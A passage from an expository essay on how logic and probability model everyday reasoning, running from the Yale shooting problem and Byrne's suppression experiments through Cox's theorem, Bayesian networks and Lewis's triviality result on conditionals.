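We get the unintended history by applying the default to the last action first. Fred was alive before the shot, so he is normally alive after it. If he survived, the gun cannot have been loaded when the trigger was pulled, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. After the gun is loaded, each history contains one exception to the rule that facts persist. Fred stops being alive in the intended history, and the gun stops being loaded in the unintended one, so we cannot choose between them by counting exceptions.

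Hanks and McDermott found the same result in other nonmonotonic logics, including McCarthy's circumscription, which assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. People reason forwards through the story and assume that guns do not unload themselves, but neither idea was in the logic.

McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) attracted attention because he had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic. In it, he turned against the project of writing common-sense knowledge as axioms, which he had once worked on himself. He argued that the project had made so little progress because it falsely assumed that much of human reasoning is deductive, or nearly so. Nonmonotonic logic was supposed to cover the remaining cases, but the shooting problem suggested that even experts could not predict what their axioms would imply.

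### What later logics repaired

One early repair was to prefer histories in which changes happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded through the wait, and Fred dies. But if you park your car on Monday and find it gone on Wednesday, the same preference leads to the conclusion, without evidence, that the thief came at the last possible moment before you looked.

A more successful repair states everything that can change a fact. In 1991, building on earlier work by others, Reiter proposed axioms of the following kind:

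- The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was neither unloading nor shooting.
- Fred is alive after an action exactly when he was alive before and the action was not shooting him with a loaded gun.

Waiting does not appear in either axiom, so the gun stays loaded, the shot kills Fred, and the unintended history is ruled out. We need about one axiom for each fact, so the program that could have needed 100,000 axioms needs about 1,000. Ordinary classical logic is enough to draw conclusions from them. But we still assume that we have listed every cause. If we learn that damp can ruin the powder, we have to replace the first axiom, because adding a new one would create a contradiction. Someone now has to withdraw conclusions from outside the logic, by editing the axioms.

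In 1992, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor addressed the penguin case with rational closure, a way of ranking defaults so that the more specific rule automatically takes precedence. But once penguins count as exceptional birds, the program no longer applies any other default about birds to them, so it can't conclude that a penguin has wings. Later, more complicated systems fix this too.

Oaksford and Chater say the nonmonotonic project quickly became "mired in difficulties", and recommend probability instead. That is too harsh for planning problems with a fixed list of actions, where the shooting problem has had workable solutions since the early 1990s. It fits the original ambition better, because none of these logics gives a general answer to Bar-Hillel's question of how a machine finds the few relevant facts among millions. Bayesian networks, which record which facts directly affect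 which others, were another response to that question, and the Bayesian account of the mind also faces a version of the frame problem.

### Byrne's library

Engineers had to write programs that could withdraw conclusions. Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, showed that people also withdraw conclusions, even those reached by modus ponens.

Byrne gave one group of participants arguments with a single conditional. One argument had the premises that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write. The participants chose between three conclusions: she will study late in the library, she will not, or she may or may not. A second group also read a conditional giving an alternative reason for going, such as "if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library", and a third group also read one giving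 an additional requirement, such as "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library". Byrne tested all four conditional inferences by replacing the premise that she has an essay to write with "she does not have an essay to write", "she will study late in the library" or "she will not study late in the library". The table gives the percentage of the time that participants drew each inference.

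| Inference | One conditional | With an alternative reason | With an additional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 96 | 96 | 38 |
| Modus tollens | 92 | 96 | 33 |
| Affirming the consequent | 71 | 13 | 54 |
| Denying the antecedent | 46 | 4 | 63 |

Classical logic is monotonic, so the extra premise cannot invalidate modus ponens or modus tollens. Yet the sentence about opening hours cut endorsement of modus ponens from 96 to 38 per cent. The form of the added sentence cannot explain this, because the sentence about the textbook has the same form and did not reduce endorsement at all. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* notes that the drop is surprising because people endorse modus ponens almost unanimously in other experiments.

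Byrne aimed the result at the mental logic of Braine and Rips. Supporters of mental logic had used earlier experiments, in which extra premises suppressed the two fallacies, to argue that people have no rules for the fallacies. Byrne said that, by the same reasoning, people have no rule for modus ponens either. Mental logicians replied that a rule applies only to premises a person accepts. Reminding participants that libraries close gives them a reason to doubt that having an essay to write is enough to get her to the library. They can keep their rule for modus ponens and decline to use it, as someone might after noticing an "out of order" sign on the drinks machine. This is a good defence of the rule, but it means the rule explains rather little, because whether people draw the conclusion now depends mostly on how they decide which premises to accept.

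The effect is robust. Neth and Beller (1999), in *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, replicated and extended it, using a version in which Ann visits the Guggenheim if she is in New York, provided that it is still open. They also found that participants could put their background knowledge into formally correct wording, so people who suppress an inference may be well aware of the knowledge they are relying on. Khemlani (2020), in *New research on factual and counterfactual conditionals*, reports that Orlando Espino and Byrne found suppression with counterfactual conditionals too. One of their examples is that if someone watered the plants, they bloomed, with the possible addition that plants also need sun.

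### A logic that fits the library

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen thought that Byrne's participants were reasoning logically, in a logic other than the classical one. In *Semantic interpretation as computation in nonmonotonic logic (2005)*, they separate two tasks: working out what a speaker means, and drawing conclusions from it. A cooperative listener tries to find an interpretation on which everything the speaker has said is true. On their account, "if she has an essay, she will study late in the library" means roughly this:

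If she has an essay *and nothing abnormal is going on*, she will study late in the library.

Listeners then use closed-world reasoning: they treat an abnormality as absent unless something they have heard or know brings it to mind. The road-crossing example in PLANNER relied on the same idea. Listeners can also assume that the reasons they have heard for going to the library are the only ones. Under that assumption, each set of premises specifies exactly when she will be there.

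With one conditional, no abnormality comes to mind, so she is in the library exactly when she has an essay. The textbook adds a separate reason to go, so she is there exactly when she has an essay or a textbook to read. When the second conditional is about opening hours instead, the listener knows that a closed library would stop someone with an essay, so the library being closed counts as an abnormality for the first conditional. Having nothing to write also counts as an abnormality for the second, because people do not usually go to a library just because it is open. So she is in the library exactly when she has an essay *and* the library is open.

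From here we can work out all twelve cases.

| Premises | She is in the library exactly when | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conditional | she has an essay | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternative reason | she has an essay or a textbook | yes | yes | no | no |
| Additional requirement | she has an essay and the library is open | no | no | yes | yes |

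Modus tollens does not follow in the last row because, if she is not in the library, either she has no essay or the library is closed, and we cannot tell which. Byrne's participants drew the inferences marked "yes" between 46 and 96 per cent of the time, and those marked "no" between 4 and 38 per cent. The account therefore accounts for the two fallacies and the two valid inferences with a single mechanism, while classical logic explains neither the fallacies nor the suppression. Of all the replies to Byrne, this is the best evidence that the problem is with classical logic in particular, and that some other logic may describe everyday reasoning well.

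The table does not predict the percentages, and the gap between 38 and 46 is narrow. Stenning and van Lambalgen attribute the variation to people's different interpretations of the premises. People in the third group who still draw modus ponens may assume that the library is open because nobody has said otherwise. Those who refuse to deny the antecedent with one conditional may allow for reasons that nobody has mentioned. This explanation is plausible, but it has the same weakness as Mary Henle's defence of human rationality, because almost any answer can be counted as correct if we choose both the interpretation and the logic after seeing it.

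The account is easier to defend when it predicts something new. In *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008), Stenning and van Lambalgen connect nonmonotonic reasoning with autism. If some autistic people find it harder to take exceptions into account, they should suppress modus ponens less than non-autistic people do. Judith Pijnacker and colleagues reported this result in autistic adults in 2009.

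A further prediction is that people's goals affect how they reason. In *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing*, Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning (2014) argue that a nonmonotonic logic suits someone trying to follow a story, while classical logic suits someone trying to win a dispute in which the opponent will seize on any counterexample. When they presented syllogisms as a dispute, participants reasoned more classically than when simply asked to draw a conclusion. People therefore seem able to reason in both ways, and the standard instructions may leave them unsure which one the experimenter wants.

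### Harman on what to believe

Gilbert Harman raised a more basic objection in *Change in View* (1986), arguing that logic is a theory of what follows from what, while reasoning is a matter of changing one's beliefs. Someone whose beliefs lead by modus ponens to an absurd conclusion may do better to give up one of those beliefs, like the person who expected a wet street and found a dry one. Harman also denied that people should believe everything that follows from their beliefs, since most of it is useless clutter. Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin make a related complaint in *Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (2015), which is that from any premise A one can validly infer "A and A", "A and A and A", and so on for ever.

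Harman's distinction weakens the argument from monotonicity. When no coke appears, a person can stop believing that 50p always produces one. Classical logic allows this, even though the earlier beliefs did imply that a coke would appear. On this view, people who withdraw conclusions are revising their premises, and we can still use classical logic to describe what follows from the premises they keep. But we also need a theory of which premises to keep, which classical logic does not provide.

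Johnson-Laird and his co-authors give an example in which the choice matters. You believe that if someone pulled the trigger, the gun fired, and that someone pulled it. Then you discover that the gun did not fire. Logic establishes that these three statements cannot all be true. Most people, they report, go further and look for an explanation, such as that someone had emptied the chamber. In effect, they still believe that someone pulled the trigger and that the gun did not fire, but they stop treating the conditional as a rule without exceptions. Someone who had loaded and checked the gun a minute earlier might keep the conditional and doubt that anyone pulled the trigger. They would resolve the same contradiction differently because their confidence in each statement is different.

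## Probability as a generalisation of logic, 1946 to 1988

Probability can represent how firmly a person holds each of several conflicting beliefs, which classical logic cannot. In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox argued that any consistent extension of logic to uncertain statements leads to the rules of probability. The physicist E. T. Jaynes developed this into a general theory of reasoning. Applying the theory to many beliefs required far more numbers than a mind or machine could handle, and in the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to use fewer.

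### The policeman and the jewellery shop

The mathematician George Pólya wrote three books on how people reach plausible conclusions, and found that even mathematicians often rely on invalid arguments before they have a proof. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, from Bayesian Spectacles, quotes what Pólya called the fundamental inductive pattern: A implies B, B is true, so A is more credible. This has the same premises as the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but concludes only that A is more credible, not that it is true.

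*Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 2003) builds on Pólya's work and opens with a story. A policeman hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a jewellery shop with a broken window. A man in a mask crawls out with a bag of jewellery, and the policeman immediately concludes that he is dishonest. This does not follow logically, because the man might own the shop. He might have been walking home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and gone in to protect his stock.

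Jaynes called arguments of this kind weak syllogisms, and distinguished three.

| What we know | What we learn | What we conclude |
|---|---|---|
| If A is true, B is true | B is true | A is more plausible |
| If A is true, B is true | A is false | B is less plausible |
| If A is true, B is more plausible | B is true | A is more plausible |

The top two rows are the two conditional fallacies with weaker conclusions. The policeman's argument is in the bottom row because not every thief wears a mask and leaves by the window.

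Bayes' theorem justifies all three. It can be written as

P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B)

If A implies B, then P(B|A) is 1, and the right-hand side becomes P(A) / P(B). Since P(B) is at most 1, learning B makes A more probable, unless we were already certain of B or had ruled out A. This is why the belief in rain rose from 0.2 to 0.71 when we assumed that rain always wets the street. The middle row follows too. If B makes A more likely, it makes not-A less likely, and applying the theorem in the other direction shows that not-A makes B less likely.

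The policeman's argument has the weakest form of the three, yet it is far more convincing than an inference from clouds to rain. *The Quantitative Rules*, the second chapter of Jaynes's book, explains why. Since P(B|A) cannot exceed 1, the evidence B can greatly raise the probability of A only if P(B) is very small. Suppose that one passer-by in a thousand at that hour is a burglar, that one burglar in ten would behave like the man in the mask, and that one innocent person in ten million would do the same. The odds that the man is a burglar then rise from about 1 to 1,000 to about 1,000 to 1. But Jaynes observed that if policemen met such men several times a night and all of the men turned out to be innocent, the policemen would soon learn to ignore them.

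Jaynes presented the rules as the design for an imaginary robot, not as psychology. He said that the inconsistencies of human brains were an interesting subject, but not the one he was studying.

### Certainty as a special case

The robot's calculations need only two rules: the sum rule, P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, and the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). From these we can derive P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

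If we allow only the probabilities 0 and 1, these rules reproduce the truth tables. The sum rule turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, as "not" does. If A is certain, supposing A changes nothing, so P(A and B) is P(B). If A is impossible, P(A and B) is 0. "A and B" therefore has probability 1 only when both parts do, and "A or B" has probability 0 only when both parts do. The product rule needs P(B|A) rather than P(B) because, for any probability between 0 and 1, multiplying P(A) by itself gives the wrong answer for "A and A".

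Modus ponens carries over too, just as modus tollens did in the wet-street example: if A implies B, learning A raises B to 1.

A probability between 0 and 1 measures confidence that a statement is true, not how true it is. In *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, Van Horn (2003) gives the example of someone who sees Jim sitting at a table. "Jim is over six feet tall" is either true or false, and the observer can be 70 per cent sure of it. "Jim is tall" may be only somewhat true, even to someone who has measured him. Probability does not directly handle such vague statements, which are common in conversation. Van Horn suggests reasoning about "Mary said that Jim is tall" instead, since that is either true or false and is evidence about his height.

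### Cox's theorem

Extending logic with probability works, but so might extending it with something else. Cox tried to rule that out by starting without probabilities. Suppose a person gives every statement a number for how credible it is, on any scale. Cox assumed roughly the following:

- Each statement gets a single real number, given what the person knows, and logically equivalent statements get the same one.
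- The number for not-A depends only on the number for A.
- The number for "A and B" depends only on the number for B and the number for A supposing B.

The last assumption means that some function F combines the two numbers. We can now work out the number for "A and B and C" in two ways, by grouping A with B or by grouping B with C. The grouping makes no difference to the meaning, so the answers must agree:

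F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Multiplication satisfies this equation. Cox showed that if F is smooth enough, it must be multiplication after a change of scale. A similar argument about "not" gives the sum rule. So the person's numbers are probabilities, possibly on a different scale. For example, someone who writes down the square of each probability would give 0.04 to rain and 0.64 to no rain. These do not add up to 1, but their square roots, 0.2 and 0.8, do.

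Each assumption has critics. Glenn Shafer objected to representing a degree of belief with one number, because it cannot distinguish believing that something is false from having no idea whether it is true. His example was whether there is life near the star Sirius. If we split probability evenly between "life" and "no life", life gets 1/2, but if we split it evenly between "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", life gets 1/3. Van Horn replies that these are different states of information, because anyone who uses the longer list already knows that life requires planets. This removes the contradiction, but Van Horn concedes that Bayesians do not agree on how to represent ignorance.

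Cox's smoothness condition also matters because it excludes the rule that the credibility of "A and B" is the lower of its two input numbers. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade showed that this rule fits the basic assumptions about "and" and "not", but that no change of scale turns the result into probabilities. Later proofs exclude the rule by requiring that greater confidence in either part always makes the whole more credible, a requirement that some people reject.

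### Halpern's counterexample and the repairs

In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, that the theorem can fail when there are only finitely many possibilities, even if F is very smooth. His example has twelve possibilities. In ordinary probability, 3/5 × 5/19 and 3/11 × 11/19 both equal 3/19. Halpern moved a tiny amount of belief from one possibility to another, so that combining 3/5 with 5/19 gives slightly less than 3/19, while combining 3/11 with 11/19 still gives exactly 3/19.

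The grouping argument would rule this out only if there were three statements with the numbers 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, each given that the earlier statements are true. It would then apply because 5/11 and 11/19 combine to give 5/19, and 3/5 and 5/11 combine to give 3/11. With twelve possibilities, no such statements exist, so the beliefs satisfy every assumption even though no change of scale makes them probabilities.

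The best-known repair, which the logician Jeff Paris stated in 1994, assumes that the person's numbers come as close as we like to every combination of three values, which requires infinitely many possibilities. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that many correct proofs therefore do not cover even a roll of two fair dice. They replace the assumption with an axiom about repeating the same event, since we can roll dice indefinitely.

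In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern acknowledged that Cox had assumed that the grouping equation holds for all numbers. Halpern thought this made matters worse, because that assumption and smoothness together already imply that F is multiplication up to a change of scale. He listed other ways to save the theorem, such as adding imaginary coin tosses to the problem or requiring the same F for every subject a person might reason about. Van Horn defended the second of these in 2003, arguing that a logic which works in only one domain has little value. This seems right for a theory of reasoning in general, since we would not want one rule for combining beliefs about dice and another for beliefs about buses.

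*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) does not use F and requires only that credibility keep four properties of propositional logic. For example, adding irrelevant information must not change the credibility of A, and if A implies B but B does not imply A, then A must be less credible than B. It follows that the probability of A is the number of truth-table lines on which both A and the premises are true, divided by the number on which the premises are true. The premise "If it rained, the street is wet" is true on three lines, and it rained on one of them, so rain has probability 1/3. Adding the premise "the street is wet" leaves two lines and raises the probability of rain to 1/2, as Pólya's pattern predicts. But the theorem covers only finite problems, and anything the person knows about the local weather has to be added to the premises as further statements.

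Cox's theorem is therefore a good argument for probability if we want one rule for all subjects and accept a single number for each belief. It gives us no reason to think that people have such numbers in their heads.

### What separate probabilities leave open

Propositional logic is truth-functional, which means that the truth values of A and B settle the truth value of "A and B". The probabilities of A and B do not generally settle the probability of "A and B". Suppose you believe to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.5 that your bus will be late. If the bus is late only on rainy days, the probability of both is 0.5. If it is late on every dry day, dry days account for 0.4 of the 0.5, and the probability of both is only 0.1. Any value between these is also possible, and the probability is 0.3 if the weather has no effect on the bus.

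No rule can calculate the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B alone. If A has probability 1/2, so does not-A. Yet "A and A" has probability 1/2, while "A and not-A" has probability 0, although each combines two statements with probability 1/2.

The betting argument for coherence also rules out giving two events together a probability outside the range set by their separate probabilities. Arguments of this kind are usually credited to Bruno de Finetti and to Frank Ramsey, who studied what he called the logic of partial belief in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. Suppose you give rain 0.6 and a late bus 0.5, but give both together only 0.05. If your beliefs fix your prices, you will pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains, and $50 for one that returns $100 if the bus is late. You will also accept $5 for promising to pay someone $100 if both happen. You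 are now $105 out of pocket, and the three bets together will return at most $100, so you lose at least $5 whatever happens.

| What happens | You receive | You pay out | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and a late bus | $200 | $100 | lose $5 |
| Rain only | $100 | nothing | lose $5 |
| Late bus only | $100 | nothing | lose $5 |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | lose $105 |

You lose money whatever happens. Raising your belief in both from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the price of your promise to $10 and removes the guaranteed loss. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes such arguments as a sanity check that rules out some sets of beliefs but does not show which of the others is best. Someone can be coherent and still badly wrong, for example by giving both together a probability of 0.45 when the bus has nothing to do with the weather.

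Sometimes a range is narrow enough to be useful. *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition* (2026) gives one for a relative of modus tollens. If P(B|A) is x and P(not-B) is y, and x + y is greater than 1, then P(not-A|not-B) is at least (x + y − 1) / xy. In the original wet-street example, P(wet|rain) was 0.9 and P(dry) was 0.74. From these alone, we know that the probability of no rain given a dry street is at least 0.96. The full calculation gives 0.97. (The philosopher Ernest Adams used limits on uncertainty to define a probabilistic kind of validity, called p-validity.)

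To answer every question about n statements exactly, we need a probability for each of the 2^n lines of their truth table. These probabilities sum to 1, so we have to supply 2^n − 1 of them, which is 31 for five statements and more than a billion for thirty.

### Pearl's networks

Most of those numbers are unnecessary if most things do not directly affect one another. In a Bayesian network, which Pearl set out in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), we draw an arrow from each statement to the statements it directly influences. We then store the probability of each statement for every combination of its direct influences. We assume that once we know those influences, we can learn more about the statement only from its consequences.

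One example network has five statements: it rained, the street cleaner passed, the street is wet, the roofs are wet, and the pavement is slippery. Rain and the cleaner influence the street, rain influences the roofs, and the wet street influences the pavement. Rain and the cleaner need one number each, the street needs four, and the roofs and pavement need two each, for a total of ten instead of 31. With thirty statements, each with at most three direct influences, 240 numbers are always enough, although exact calculation in a large network can still take impractically long.

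McCarthy and Hayes had declined to attach probabilities to sentences partly because people rarely have the information to choose them. A network still has this problem, but it uses probabilities that people are more likely to know, such as how often the street is wet after the cleaner passes on a dry night. Whoever builds the network also has to decide where its arrows go.

### Explaining away

We can now work out what happens when the person at the window learns about the cleaner. The prior probability of rain is still 0.2, and the cleaner passes on 10 per cent of mornings, whether or not it rained. The probability that the street is wet is 1 if it rained and the cleaner passed, 0.95 if only the cleaner passed, 0.889 if it only rained, and 0.0056 if neither happened. These figures agree with the earlier likelihoods.

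| Case, with a wet street | Calculation | Probability | After seeing the wet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and cleaner | 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| Rain only | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.889 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Cleaner only | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.292 |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.0056 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

The wet street raises the belief in rain to 0.69, as before, and the belief that the cleaner passed from 0.1 to 0.37. If the person then learns that the cleaner did pass, only the two cases in which the cleaner passed remain. The belief in rain becomes 0.020 / 0.096, or about 0.21, almost what it was before they looked outside. If they learn instead that the cleaner did not pass, the belief in rain rises to 0.98.

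This effect is known as explaining away. The cleaner and the rain are independent, so for someone who doesn't know the street is wet, learning about the cleaner leaves the probability of rain at 0.2. The cleaner makes rain less likely only when the street is known to be wet, because either could explain the water. Peharz, who credits Pearl with pointing out how closely this matches common sense, gives the example of a doctoral student whose disappointing results could be due to a wrong theory or a bug in the code. Finding a bug is some relief because it makes it less likely that the theory is wrong.

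Default logic can also withdraw the conclusion that it rained, but only if someone has written the cleaner into the rule as an exception or given another rule priority, neither of which is necessary here. The figure of 0.0056 even makes some allowance for burst pipes and other causes that are not in the diagram. But the result depends on the arrows being right. If the council cancels cleaning after a rainy night, the cleaner is direct evidence against rain, and 0.21 is too high.

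### What probability takes from logic

Probability theory presupposes logic. Boole recognised that we can add the probabilities of two statements only if we know that they cannot both be true, and Cox's derivation uses Boole's algebra throughout.

Jaynes would have agreed that probability depends on logic, since he presented it as an extension of logic, with deduction as the limiting case. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the dependence makes probability circular. But it also means that probability cannot replace logic in an account of reasoning, and that we have to choose which logic to extend. Mark Colyvan objected that Cox's theorem presupposes that every statement is either true or false. Van Horn replied that the aim was to extend classical logic, but this will not satisfy anyone who thinks everyday reasoning follows a different logic.

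A more serious difficulty is that coherence requires people to know all the logical consequences of what they believe. Every tautology must have probability 1, and equivalent statements must have equal probabilities, even though it may take "immense mathematical labor", as Jaynes put it, to discover that they are equivalent.

Most people would be unsure whether 1,022,117 is prime. If they checked that it does not divide by 3 or by 7, they would reasonably become more confident that it is, which fits Pólya's pattern exactly. But the number equals 1,009 × 1,013, so someone who knew all the consequences of arithmetic would have assigned a probability of 0 to its being prime from the start. Pólya drew his pattern from watching mathematicians test conjectures, but an ideally coherent reasoner would have no use for it for that purpose.

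Bayesians can reply that coherence is an ideal, and that classical logic has the same problem if we take it to require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. They can also treat "1,022,117 is prime" as an unanalysed statement, p, and require coherence only for the connections that the person has noticed. The person can then give p any probability and revise it after each check. This describes ordinary reasoning better, but it needs a separate theory of how people notice such connections.

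Cox and Van Horn extend propositional logic, which can represent "every child in the class has a friend there" only as a single letter or as a combination of statements about particular children. Predicate logic, which has symbols for "all" and "some", can express the sentence directly.

The usual reply is to write such sentences out in full. Van Horn notes that if we know all the individuals, "all" becomes a long "and" and "some" becomes a long "or", as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's finite languages allow. For a class of 25 children, we need 600 statements of the form "this child counts that one as a friend". The sentence then means that for each child, at least one of 24 statements is true. This works, but if another child joins the class, we need 50 more statements and must rewrite the sentence.

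A claim about every member of a collection is harder to believe when the collection has no fixed limit. If each raven is black with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are black is 0.37 for a hundred ravens and 0.00004 for a thousand, and it approaches zero as the number grows. If we count truth-table lines equally, as Van Horn's theorem requires, and add no other premises, the ravens' colours are independent, so seeing ninety-nine black ravens leaves the probability that the hundredth is black at 1/2. A person who has seen many black ravens would normally not treat their colours as independent. Van Horn answers that background knowledge belongs in the premises, so we have to add whatever we know that connects one raven's colour to another's.

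## What "if" means: from truth tables to conditional probability, 1926 to today

In the wet-street example, "if it rained, the street is wet" has two candidate probabilities. Read as a material conditional, the sentence is false only if it rained and the street is dry. That case has a probability of 0.02, so the conditional has a probability of 0.98. The other candidate is the conditional probability P(wet|rain), which is 0.9. The material conditional's probability is never lower than the conditional probability. The difference is P(no rain) × P(dry|rain), which here is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. It can be very large when the "if" clause is unlikely to be true.

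### The paradoxes of the material conditional

On the material reading, "it did not rain" implies both "if it rained, the street is wet" and "if it rained, the street is dry". Also, "the street is wet" implies "if there was a drought, the street is wet". Inferring "if p then q" from not-p, or from q, is valid by the truth table but looks absurd. Philosophers call these two patterns the paradoxes of the material conditional.

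Over and Evans show that treating "if" as the material conditional has odd consequences for someone making a decision. Suppose we are considering a cryptocurrency scheme and wonder about "if we invest, our money will be in honest hands". At first we think it equally likely that we will invest or not, and that the scheme is honest or not. The material conditional is false only if we invest and the scheme is a fraud, which has a probability of 0.25, so the conditional has a probability of 0.75. Then we learn more, and lower the probability that the scheme is honest to 0.1 and the probability that we will invest to 0.02. The probability of investing in a fraud is now 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018, so the probability of the material conditional rises to about 0.98. On this reading, we have become more confident that our money would be safe in the scheme even though we are now surer that it is a scam.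 The conditional probability that the scheme is honest, given that we invest, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, as it should.

In 1991 Johnson-Laird and Byrne, who then treated "if" as the material conditional, accepted the paradoxical inferences as valid. They thought the inferences seem wrong because the conclusion contains less information than the premise. That is a fair point about conversation, since it would be unhelpful to say "if we invest, our money will be in honest hands" when we mean only that we won't invest. But Over and Evans reply that the investors are reasoning privately from their own beliefs, with no listener to mislead.

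### Ramsey's test and de Finetti's bets

In 1926 Frank Ramsey defined the degree of belief in q given p by the odds at which a person would bet on q, in a bet valid only if p is true. He said that this was not the degree of belief in "if p then q". Three years later he brought the two much closer together in a footnote (quoted in full in López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird, 2021, *The probability of conditionals*). He wrote that two people who argue about "if p, then q?" while unsure of p are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then arguing about q. In 1968 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker added that they should otherwise change their beliefs as little as possible. Philosophers now call this procedure the Ramsey test. It works even when the person has no probability for p, as when someone is still deciding whether to invest.

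Bruno de Finetti developed the betting idea into a truth table in the 1930s. If you bet that "if it rained, the street is wet", you win when it rained and the street is wet, and you lose when it rained and the street is dry. If it did not rain, the bet is off and you get your money back. De Finetti called the conditional true in the first case, false in the second and void in the third.

In 1966 Peter Wason found much the same pattern in people's judgements. His participants called a conditional true when p and q were both true, false when p was true and q false, and irrelevant when p was false. Psychologists named this the "defective" truth table because they took the material conditional to be correct. Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues (2018), in *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables*, argue that it is not defective. They also asked people about "and", "or" and "not"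 when some of the parts were uncertain. De Finetti's system fit the answers best of the nine three-valued systems they compared.

Richard Jeffrey later replaced "void" with the conditional probability. For "if it rained, the street is wet", the three tables look like this:

| Case | Material conditional | De Finetti | Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet street | true | true | 1 |
| Rain, dry street | false | false | 0 |
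| No rain, wet street | true | void | 0.9 |
| No rain, dry street | true | void | 0.9 |

Jeffrey's version solves two problems. First, "if it rained and thundered, it rained" should be certain on every night, but de Finetti's table makes it void whenever there was no rain, while Jeffrey's gives it the value 1. López-Astorga and colleagues raised the second problem. Most people would call "if Anna has flu, then she is healthy" false. In de Finetti's table a conditional is false only when its first part is true, so we could infer from this that Anna has flu. Followers of de Finetti answer that people often call a conditional "false" simply because its conditional probability is close to 0, and that we can't infer from that whether Anna is ill.

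### The Equation and Lewis's proof

In 1965 Ernest Adams proposed that the probability of "if p then q" is P(q|p). The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who defended the thesis in 1995, called it the Equation, and Oaksford and Chater built their models of conditional inference on it. Jeffrey's table gives the same result. If we weight each row by its probability, the average of the last column is 0.18 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.9, which is P(q|p).

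In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis proved that the Equation conflicts with the natural assumption that a conditional such as "if it rained, the street is wet" is an ordinary proposition, true or false in each possible case whatever anyone believes. If it is, the Equation cannot hold for every coherent set of beliefs.

1. If the person learns that the street is wet, P(wet|rain) becomes 1, so the conditional must have a probability of 1.
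2. If the person learns instead that the street is dry, P(wet|rain) becomes 0, so the conditional must have a probability of 0.
3. Before looking, the person thinks the street is wet with probability 0.26. The probability of any proposition is the average of its values in the two cases, so the conditional has a probability of 0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 0, which is 0.26.
4. But the Equation says that it is 0.9.

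The same steps work for any p and q, as long as q is neither certain nor ruled out given p, and they always give P(q|p) = P(q). That would mean rain is no evidence of a wet street. Philosophers call this a triviality result, because the Equation could hold only for people whose beliefs are so simple that nothing is evidence of anything else.

Lewis proved that no proposition, however we define it, has a probability that always matches P(q|p). The result applies to the material conditional and to the conditionals that Stalnaker and Lewis himself had defined in terms of possible worlds. It does not show that people are wrong to judge conditionals by conditional probability.

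Lewis responded by giving up the Equation. Adams kept it and denied that conditionals are true or false. His view makes it hard to say what "it is not the case that if p then q" means, or how a conditional can be part of a longer sentence. López-Astorga and colleagues also object that people readily infer "if Wordsworth didn't write *The Ancient Mariner*, Coleridge did" from "Wordsworth or Coleridge wrote it". If Adams is right, this inference goes from a sentence with a truth value to one without.

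Jeffrey's table also avoids the problem, because its values for nights without rain do not change to 1 or 0 when we consider only wet or only dry streets. If we keep the table as it was before the person looked, the conditional averages about 0.97 over the cases with a wet street and about 0.88 over the cases with a dry one. Weighting these by 0.26 and 0.74 gives 0.9, as the Equation requires. But the table depends on the person's beliefs. Two people who disagree about how often rain wets the street have different tables for the same sentence, and we then need some other account of what they disagree about.

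### Validity for uncertain premises

A valid inference guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true, but people are rarely sure of their premises. Adams therefore defined the uncertainty of a statement as 1 minus its probability. An inference is p-valid if, for all coherent beliefs, the conclusion's uncertainty is no greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

Modus ponens is p-valid. If you believe "if p then q" to degree 0.8 and p to degree 0.9, the uncertainties add up to 0.3, so you must believe q to at least degree 0.7. If we also assume the Equation, coherence sets narrower limits. "p and q" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The cases where p is false have a probability of 0.1, and q may be true in all, some or none of them, so your belief in q must lie between 0.72 and 0.82. When the premises are very doubtful, p-validity doesn't restrict your belief in q.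 If you believe the conditional to degree 0.2 and p to degree 0.1, the uncertainties add up to 1.7, and any belief in q is allowed.

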